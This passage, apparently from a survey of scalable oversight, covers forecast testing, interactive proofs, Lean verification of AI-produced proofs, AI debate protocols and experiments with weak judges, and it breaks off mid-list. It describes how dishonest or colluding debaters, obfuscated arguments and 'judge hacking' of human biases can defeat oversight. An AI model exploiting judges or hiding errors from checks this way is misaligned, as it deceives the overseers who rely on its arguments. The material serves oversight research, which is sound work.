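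"Polynomial time" also covers programs of very different speeds. For any limit on a forecaster's running time, Fortnow and Vohra construct a somewhat slower test that every forecaster within the limit fails. The test uses a string like the one in Putnam's argument, and if the limit is polynomial, an efficient program can generate that string. The forecaster in Chung and colleagues' theorem can pass this test only by exceeding the limit. So a tester who knows how much computing time the forecaster has can choose a test that is too hard for it, while a forecaster with enough extra time can pass a test already chosen. Hu and Shmaya find the same pattern without time limits. They construct a computable test that no computable forecaster can be sure of passing, but a forecaster that could also determine whether any given program ever stops could pass every computable test.

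Fortnow and Vohra suggest that Sandroni's theorem therefore has little relevance to practical forecasting, which seems too strong. Their factoring test passes everyone unless the data contain a correct factorisation, so no one who forecasts real weather would fail it. Calibration tests are used in practice, and efficient methods for passing them already exist. An evaluator judging a more capable source should also expect the source to have more computing time than the test.

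### A tester with a prior

The tester can escape Sandroni's theorem by allowing some informed forecasters to fail. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives the tester a prior over laws of nature, from which the tester makes daily forecasts of its own. The forecaster passes if two conditions hold in the long run:

- The forecaster's probabilities make the actual weather more likely than the tester's do.
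- The forecaster's probabilities keep differing from the tester's, so that the squared differences add up to infinity.

The second condition stops a forecaster from gambling until it is ahead and then copying the tester forever.

Suppose the tester believes that each day's probability of rain is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The tester then always forecasts 50%. An informed forecaster, who knows each day's probability, typically gains on the tester by a factor of about 1.21 a day, or more than 100 million after 100 days. A forecaster who picks each probability at random falls behind by a factor of about 0.74 a day. Stewart proves that, under the tester's prior, an uninformed forecaster has no chance of passing, whatever method it uses.

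An informed forecaster can fail the test if the tester quickly learns the true probabilities without help, but then the tester hardly needs a forecaster. The test also doesn't work with every prior. If the tester considers only two laws and thinks them equally likely, an uninformed forecaster can pick one and be right half the time.

The main weakness is that the protection against uninformed forecasters depends on the prior. Suppose each day has a 90% chance of rain, independent of other days. The tester in the example never learns this, because its prior treats each day's probability as unrelated to the last. Someone who always says "70%" then easily beats the tester's 50% and passes, even though 70% is far from the truth. A tester with a misspecified prior may pass anyone who notices what the prior leaves out.

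### A restricted class of laws

A tester without a prior may still assume that the true probability law belongs to some class, and reject any forecaster who announces a law outside it. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, works out when this assumption is enough to test a forecaster. The forecaster announces a complete law at the start. The tester imagines a Bayesian with a prior over the class, and passes the forecaster if its law gave the actual data a higher probability than the Bayesian did.

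Without a restriction, this test is very easy to pass. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of weather. The forecaster picks one at random, declares it impossible, and raises the probability of all the others slightly above the Bayesian's. It passes unless the chosen sequence occurs, so it fails with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

Now suppose the tester accepts only laws under which it rains with the same probability every day, independently. The forecaster can no longer single out one sequence and has to name the probability. If the true probability is 50% and the Bayesian starts with every value equally likely, the results are approximately as follows:

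| Days | Chance that an informed forecaster passes | Chance that a random guess passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 3% |

Pomatto proves that a class is testable exactly when some prior over it produces an average law that is far from every law in the class. This condition blocks step 3 of Sandroni's argument. When nature randomises among laws in the class, the forecaster's best reply is to announce their average, but the tester rejects that average because it is outside the class. Pomatto also shows that, for a given amount of data and a given rate of wrongly rejecting informed forecasters, some test of this kind is at least as hard to manipulate as any other.

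But if the true law is outside the class, the tester rejects every forecaster who reports it. The tester then has the same problem as a Bayesian evaluator with a misspecified class, and may reject the only forecasters who could have shown that the class was wrong.

### Several forecasters

An evaluator who can't supply a benchmark may be able to use another forecaster as one. In the example of alternating weather, Ada's forecasts give each day's outcome twice the probability that Bruno's do. After ten days the odds favour her by 1,024 to 1, which the evaluator can calculate without a theory of weather. Foster and Vohra credit Al-Najjar and Weinstein with showing that, if one of two forecasters is informed, such a comparison can identify which one, to any desired reliability and within a fixed time.

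Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on days selected by what the others said. Bruno is calibrated overall, but it always rains on the days when Ada says "100%" and he says "50%". Bruno can't plan for this unless he knows what Ada will say. If he knows her method and how the tester will compare them, her forecasts become part of a known test, and Sandroni's theorem applies again.

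These tests work only if at least one forecaster is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that when the tester wants to select only a forecaster who knows the truth, several uninformed forecasters can each produce forecasts that pass, without coordinating. A comparison can therefore show that one AI model forecasts better than another without showing that either forecasts well.

### Asking for more than the record

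The tests above mainly use the forecasts and outcomes that occurred, but a tester may also be able to examine the forecaster. A tester that has the whole forecasting method can see what the forecaster would have said after weather that never happened. An uninformed forecaster can't beat some of the tests that use this information, but those tests may take an extremely long time to reject such a forecaster.

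Dwork and colleagues study a related problem in which a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board tries to distinguish patients' real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the program's probabilities. If the board sees only past patients and the predictions for them, some program can always pass, and its size grows in proportion to the size of the board's tests. That program may pass even if its predictions don't match the true probabilities.

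If the board can also ask the program about patients of its choice, it can check the program's answers against one another. Under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard, the program may then have to be far larger than the board's tests to pass them. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query risk-prediction programs, rather than having to rely on historical predictions alone.

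### What a track record can establish

An evaluator who relies only on a record of probabilities, and assumes nothing about the world, can't rule out that a source is ignorant and has learned to pass the test. The record is still useful, because many poor forecasters aren't trying to beat any test. In Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits, which Foster and Vohra quote, optimists gave a 65% probability to favourable outcomes that happened only 15% of the time. A bad record is good evidence against a source, but a good record is much weaker evidence in its favour if the source knew how the evaluator would score it. The evaluator should therefore at least ask whether the source did better than a simple benchmark or a rival.

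Sandroni's theorem does not apply to answers that the evaluator can mark right or wrong. It applies to forecasts because the test must pass an informed forecaster even when the weather is as random as a fair coin toss and the best possible forecast is 50%. In an exam, each question has a correct answer, so a candidate who replies that both answers are equally likely gets no marks.

In Pomatto's terms, the examiner restricts the class to laws that fix every answer in advance. For yes-or-no questions, the average of all these laws is a fair coin, which is far from each of them, so the class is testable. A candidate who knows nothing has to commit to one list of answers. However the candidate randomises, there is some answer key for twenty questions that they have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of matching.

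The grader's twenty correct answers are therefore evidence of ability on easy questions, while twenty calibrated forecasts might not be. If the grader instead asks the solver for probabilities on hard questions, it must learn the correct answers to some of them before it can check the solver's calibration.

An uninformed solver needs those answers too, because all the methods for becoming calibrated without knowledge adjust each forecast to the outcomes so far. Without that feedback, no solver ignorant of the weather could be calibrated both in a place where it always rains and in one where it never does. If the grader stops marking when the questions become hard, a solver that relied on this feedback will lose its calibration, and the grader won't be able to tell.

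## Checking claims by interactive proof and debate

An evaluator that relies on a source's motives, design or record has to assume something about the source. It can avoid this by checking the claim itself, for example by multiplying a number's proposed factors to confirm them.

Interactive proofs extend this to claims that are much harder to check. A powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a limited verifier, which then accepts or rejects the claim. The procedure must have two properties:

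- Completeness: if the claim is true, a capable prover can get the verifier to accept it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier almost always rejects it, whatever the prover does.

Soundness holds against every possible prover, including one that is far more capable than the verifier and knows exactly how the check works. The verifier therefore needs no hypotheses about the prover, so it can't have a misspecified class of them, but it does need a precisely stated claim.

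### Two graphs and a coin

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming. Showing that they are not seems much harder, because two graphs with 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible renamings to rule out. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a short test:

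1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the points at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier started from.
4. If the prover is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise it repeats the test with a new flip.

Suppose each graph has four points and three lines. In one the points form a chain, and in the other one point is joined to the other three. No matter how the verifier renames the points, the prover can look for a point with three lines, so it always answers correctly.

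Now suppose both graphs are chains, and the prover falsely claims that they are not isomorphic. A shuffled chain looks the same whichever graph it came from, so the prover can't tell from it how the coin landed. In each round the prover, however clever, has a one-half chance of being right. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

That figure holds for every prover because it depends only on the verifier's own coin flips. It differs from the probability that the claim is false, which also depends on the verifier's prior. Suppose the verifier gives the claim a 1% chance of being true, and thinks this prover would pass the whole test half the time if it were. After 20 correct answers, the odds are about 5,300 to 1 in favour of the claim. A failed test is much weaker evidence against the claim, because the prover may be unable or unwilling to show a difference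 that exists.

### What IP = PSPACE covers

IP is the class of problems for which a verifier can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponentially many steps. Adi Shamir proved that IP and PSPACE are the same class. A verifier can therefore check in polynomial time some claims that it could not work out for itself, such as who wins a long board game under perfect play.

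The proof replaces logic with arithmetic. Suppose a prover claims that "x or y" is true for all four combinations of true and false, when it is true for only three. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, x + y − xy is 1 when the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The verifier could add up the four values itself, but with 50 variables there would be about 10¹⁵. Instead, it asks the prover to add the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as an unknown.

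An honest prover sends x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, for a total of 3. A prover that claims 4 must send a different straight line, such as 2x + 1. The verifier picks a random number between 1 and a million, say 5, and substitutes it for x. The formula gives 6, but the prover's line gives 11. Two different lines cross at most once, so the verifier misses the lie with probability at most one in a million. With 50 variables, the verifier handles one variable per round and has to evaluate the formula only once, at the end.

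To do this, the verifier has to evaluate the formula at x = 5, even though 5 is neither true nor false. It can do so because it has the formula. Human judgement, however, is a black box, meaning that one can ask it questions but can't look inside. A lawyer, for example, can't say whether a contract would be fair if one of its clauses had the value 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a black box.

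### Proof checkers

Mathematicians can state many claims precisely enough for a machine to check. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A grader who can't judge a solver's answers to hard mathematical questions could ask the solver to prove them in Lean, and would then not need to rely on the solver's record on easy questions.

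AI mathematics now relies heavily on such checks. The method taught in school multiplies two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in about n³ operations. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the lowest achievable exponent had been an open question for more than fifty years. In November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page paper, written by an AI model, that claims to prove the exponent is exactly 9/4.

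Few people could follow the whole argument, but anyone with a computer can check the Lean proof of the exponent. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes rebuilding the proof's 592 modules and running them through two checkers written in different programming languages. Both accepted the proof, so a bug in one checker is unlikely to explain the result. People can also follow half of the result by reading Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

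A certificate can justify belief before anyone understands the proof. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by the computer scientist Henry Yuen, discusses a proof by OpenAI's model that extended one of his results. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because it had reportedly been formalized in Lean, but he expected to need some time to digest it.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the proofs also wrote the Lean certificates. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, warns that Lean proofs do not show that the results prove what they are supposed to. Checking the statements is much less work than checking the proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader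 has to compare twelve formal statements with their intended meanings instead of reading 249 pages.

But small details in the formal statement can matter. For counting numbers, which have no negatives, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose a solver uses counting numbers to state that a firm's revenue minus its costs will never fall below zero, and then proves it. The proof will pass, but the statement is true of every firm, including those whose costs exceed their revenue.

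The matrix paper shows a less obvious gap, which is that a proof checker can establish that a statement is true without anyone realising why it matters. The paper includes a theorem about how hard it is to tell whether all the items in a list are different. The Lean version covers tensor networks but not ordinary logic circuits. Go Check Yourself gives a separate Lean proof connecting the two, and an example showing that the theorem isn't true merely because nothing fits its definitions. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI had not noticed what the theorem implied about circuits until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

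### Debate

Most claims that people want to check have no formal statement. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI model to help check such claims. Two models, here called Alice and Bob, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each model for winning.

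"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better to the judge. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear everything about both places, because each debater has a reason to raise the point that most damages the other's case. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

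Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The judge asks how many are in each half of the range. She has to lie about at least one half to reach seven, so she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that only 11 and 13 are in the upper half, so he challenges her count for that half. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and he challenges the second count. Two rounds later, she is claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can easily check. For primes below 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, the debate would take 60 rounds.

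Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the judge is a black box, because the judge only has to answer ordinary questions. But soundness now depends on what the source does. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two models with equal abilities and proper incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. If Bob is too weak to find Alice's lie, or cooperates with her, the judge has no protection. The evaluator therefore needs a hypothesis about its sources again, although a much simpler one than a description of how they behave.

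### Obfuscated arguments

Bob may fail even if he is honest and as capable as Alice. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can prove her wrong with a fast test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. But suppose Alice instead divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, which is infeasible. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

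In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem, after testing debate with human judges and debaters. They don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing for primes. But in their tests, dishonest debaters could build similar arguments about every physics question, and nobody could easily find the mistake.

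The debaters chose a plausible subclaim that would have about a 50% chance of being true if their answer were wrong, and argued that it supported the answer. After doing this enough times, they either were defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. Neither side knew which assumptions were false.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments often have that form too. An honest critic may say that a flawed argument contains an error he can't find, but a dishonest critic would say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will be right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if it were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

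### Writing the argument out in full

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's doubly-efficient debate takes the first option. Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any error by going through the steps in order, so he needs little more computing power than it took to write the argument. In the factoring example, Alice would have to write out every failed division, which is impossible for a large enough x.

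The amount of human judgement needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. For example, human raters might need to read only one passage of a very long contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for raters who disagree. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges this, raters read the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who find the flaw is close enough to 75%. Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument, so this version is efficient only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to them.

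The drawback, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, is that an AI model may reach an answer by a short calculation whose human-checkable version is far too long to write. The debaters would then have to break the claim into parts and examine only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Making Bob estimate instead of choose

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob admit that he doesn't know where the error is:

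1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until a human can judge the result.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she correctly says whether it was too high or too low. In earlier rounds, the protocol measures his error by comparing his estimate with his later ones. In the last round, it compares his estimate with the human's judgement.

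Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of x into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of the claims is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which, so Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, and his estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she hides the error among ten more subclaims in the next round, he will be off by at most about 0.01. Alice can't earn much from such small errors without knowing which claim is false.

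Bob resembles the uninformed forecaster who passes every test, but here his ability to pass protects the judge. He needs only probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. The proof adapts methods that Dwork and colleagues developed for auditing predictions. The computing power Bob may need grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time.

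Bob can also use small doubts to defeat a correct argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten subclaims, all of which are true. Bob says that exactly one is false, but that he doesn't know which. His probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, but if exactly one is false, the conclusion is certainly false. The protocol's guarantee that Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If two thirds of many studies support a conclusion that needs only a majority, ρ is about 4.

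The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Its definition of stability now limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability, rather than changes in conditional probabilities. The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion, and each of the 66 has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority will almost never change. But suppose there is a 40% chance that a quarter of the supporting studies used the same faulty data, and nobody knows which quarter. Each study still has about a 10% chance of being wrong, but the majority now has a 40% chance of changing. A limit on conditional probabilities can exclude such cases, because once several studies have turned out to be wrong, the next is much more likely to be wrong too.

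Bob can avoid losing to false arguments whether or not they are stable, so the judge doesn't have to check stability to be safe. But this guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Bob's strategy must also fit Alice's, so training has to let him adapt each time she changes.

### Sampling where an error would matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both restrictions with a simpler protocol. Suppose Alice defends a claim that is true if most published papers support it, and she says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so she is lying about at least one sixth of all the papers, or at least a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob doesn't have to know which papers she is lying about, because picking one of her supporting papers at random gives him at least a 1/4 chance of catching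 a lie.

If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the result, so Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors. She therefore has to find an argument that holds despite some errors.

For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is the ρ from the definition of stability. He then picks one subclaim at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim.

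The debate continues with the subclaim he picks, which Alice must break down in the same way. After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim. One debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so it takes about ρᵈ debates to have a good chance of catching it. For three levels, the figures are:

| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Bob's chance of picking an error | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
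| Two thirds of papers agree, a majority is enough | 4 | 1/4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, a majority is enough | 50 | 1/50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 steps must be right | 99 | 1/99 | 970,299 |

In the first case, 300 debates, each requiring one human judgement, would catch a false claim about 99% of the time. Examining all the subclaims of 99 papers at each level would require 970,299 human judgements.

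Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. In the proof, the judge and an honest Bob work together and can see the whole tree of subclaims. The proof counts every question about human judgement, whether a person answers it or Bob predicts the answer. If each level has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, being right 95% of the time takes at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions. With fewer questions, some set of errors could overturn the conclusion and usually go unnoticed. Doubly-efficient debate is also subject to this limit, because it needs fewer human judgements but Bob still has to examine every step.

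### Spot checks with one prover

The verifier may not need Bob if an argument's conclusion holds despite some errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi study calculations that consult a black box many times, such as a contract review that asks a human about each passage. No efficient protocol with a single prover can work for all such calculations, because if one wrong answer can change the result, the verifier has to check every answer. But if the result stays the same unless more than 5% of the answers are wrong, the verifier can check 90 answers at random. This gives about a 99% chance of finding an error when there are enough to change the result.

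The full protocol is more complicated, because later questions may depend on earlier answers, and the prover has to show that it asked the right ones. The protocol restores the main advantage of interactive proofs, since the verifier no longer needs an honest second model. However, the most efficient versions still make an assumption about the source, because they are secure only against provers with limited computing power. The calculation also has to be fixed in advance, whereas debaters can choose how to break down a claim as they go.

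### How much of a debate a judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. Suppose Alice defends the result of a calculation with about a million elementary logical steps. She writes down the result of every step, and Bob gives the number of a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads this number, which takes 20 bits, and then the step's result and two inputs, which take one bit each, for a total of 23 bits.

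Their February 2026 paper proves that something similar works for every problem that a polynomial-time judge can decide by debate. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, and they estimate it at about 20 for a million-bit question. It can't be much lower if every bit of the question can affect the answer, because the judge must be able to look up any of them.

These debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between realistic ones would also require so few bits. The judge also follows a known mathematical rule. A human judge might need to read only a few words of a debate but still take a week to decide whether they are true.

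### Claims with no agreed check

All these methods need either a precise claim or a judge who can settle the final subclaims. "This policy will make people's lives better" may break down into parts on which competent judges still disagree. An evaluator could replace it with a precise claim, such as "this policy will raise average incomes by 2%", but the proof would then be only about incomes. Debate also can't settle questions that depend on evidence nobody can show the judge, such as the result of a hidden coin toss, an example Irving and colleagues give.

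A source may also know something without having an argument the judge could follow. A doctor who has seen hundreds of patients might recognise a rare disease but be unable to justify the diagnosis step by step to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can reasonably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could justify this way. Even when their honest debaters had such an argument, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

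### Wrong answers from the judge

The theorems about debate assume that the human judge's answers are correct, or correct on average. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of simple questions. If the final question were chosen at random, these errors would affect about 1% of debates. But Alice decides how to break down her claim, so she may be able to build an argument out of the questions that the judge gets wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for when AI systems learn to exploit people's biases in this way.

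Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. That advantage disappears if the judges share a misconception, and Alice can look for one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about a limited set of questions. Stable arguments should help if the wrong answers are few and scattered, but not if Alice can make most of her subclaims depend on the same mistake.

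### True arguments that fail the test

A judge who rejects unstable arguments will reject some true claims. An ordinary mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so a 1,000-step proof has ρ = 1,000 if the steps are the subclaims. The same is true of an argument that a program is secure because none of its 1,000 parts has a flaw. Losing the debate is therefore poor evidence that such a claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. They argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise judgements.

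That is reasonable advice for reviews of scientific papers, but some important claims are both delicate and too imprecise to formalize. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate gives the example of contracts, in which a misplaced comma has cost companies millions of dollars. Lean can't check how a court would read a comma, and one mistake can overturn an argument that every comma is right, just as it can overturn a proof. The debaters would have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, which is possible only if the argument is short enough.

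## Experiments with weaker judges of stronger models

The theorems about debate assume a judge who answers simple questions correctly. To test real judges, researchers use questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. A stronger model answers a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, evaluates the answer, often after reading arguments about it. The researchers then compare the verdicts with an answer key to measure how often the judge accepts a false answer, which the grader can't do with hard questions.

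These experiments use questions that are beyond the judge but that someone can answer, because the experimenters need an answer key. The judge may be weaker because it lacks information, such as a passage that only the stronger model has read. It may lack the skill to work out the answer even when it sees everything relevant. Or it may lack the right hypothesis, because it starts from a false belief or shares a misconception with the model it judges.

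Two experiments from 2024 suggest that debate helps a judge more when the judge lacks information the debaters have. Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage the judge couldn't read, and debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic tasks that the judge could see in full, and debate's advantage was smaller on those tasks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the gain with hidden passages came from debaters supplying evidence, not from the judge checking better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that when the judge had all the information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered unaided.

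### Judges that lack information

A more capable judge does little to make up for missing information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same judge the same output with and without the material the output was supposed to respect. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include this information. The judge read this reply three times and found nothing wrong. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

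The researchers tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the document did far better than the best judge without it.

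Some extra material makes a judge less accurate. When a judge of news summaries saw the original article, its balanced accuracy was 0.77. Adding a correct summary written by a person reduced this to 0.62, and the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged rose from 31% to 70%. The judge probably treated that summary as the only acceptable one and flagged true sentences missing from it. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

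With only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. But if the model being judged selects those sentences, it can leave out the one that contradicts its claim.

Feedback from an uninformed judge can also make responses worse. Kumar and colleagues had two small models respond to instructions and then revise their responses, using a program to check how many of the requirements were met. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised them using reports from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met only 70%. They met 87% when the models were told to revise without a report, and 90% when the models were given an exact list of the failed requirements. The judge was a more capable model than the writers, so a lack of skill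 doesn't explain the drop.

The researchers wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the bar they had set, so their measurements deserve more confidence than the theory behind them. The experiments also provide little evidence about large gaps in skill, because people had already marked most of the errors, so a person with the source could recognise them. Even with errors like these, a judge may be unable to use the source it is given. On summaries of long documents, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

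### Judges that lack skill

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so they mainly lacked skill. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model also played a critic, who said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. Neither version forced a model to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Some earlier experiments did, and this made consultancy look worse than necessary.

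The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of solutions deserving the verdict that receive it. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 43%, because it identifies no incorrect solutions.

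The table gives the results for all five pairings. The third and fourth columns show how many problems each model solved alone. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the matter for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Judge checked: consultancy, then debate |
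|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, mainly because consultancy worked better with that prompt.

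The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which judges benefited from debate. The largest Qwen model and the largest gpt-oss model each solved about 9 percentage points more problems than their judges, but only the Qwen judge gained from debate. Elasky and colleagues found two other conditions that distinguished the cases where debate helped from those where it didn't.

First, the critic had to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points. Second, the judge had to treat the critique as a claim to check, for example by working through an input that the critic says makes a program fail. The two judges that didn't benefit often just summarised what the critic had said. The experiment can't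 show whether either condition would be enough by itself, because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

When debate helped, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer incorrect solutions, a share that fell by 7 to 10 points. Later rebuttals made almost no difference, as judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A procedure with only one answer and one independent critique therefore provided nearly all the benefit.

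Elasky and colleagues recommend checking, before relying on debate, that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. This is sensible where an answer key exists, but the grader can't measure the critic's advantage on hard questions, and an advantage on easy ones might not carry over. Every judge in the experiment could also solve some of the problems alone. A much weaker judge might be unable to follow a counterexample and could then only accept or reject the critic's claims without verifying them.

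### Letting the stronger models settle it

If a weak judge can't decide between two experts, the experts might resolve the disagreement first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July, tested this on 620 expert-level questions in which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right:

1. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
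2. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. The exchange continues until the models agree, or for at most five turns.
4. A much weaker judge reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

In the debate version, each model had to keep defending its first answer. Average accuracy across two pairs of strong models, two judges and three sets of questions was as follows:

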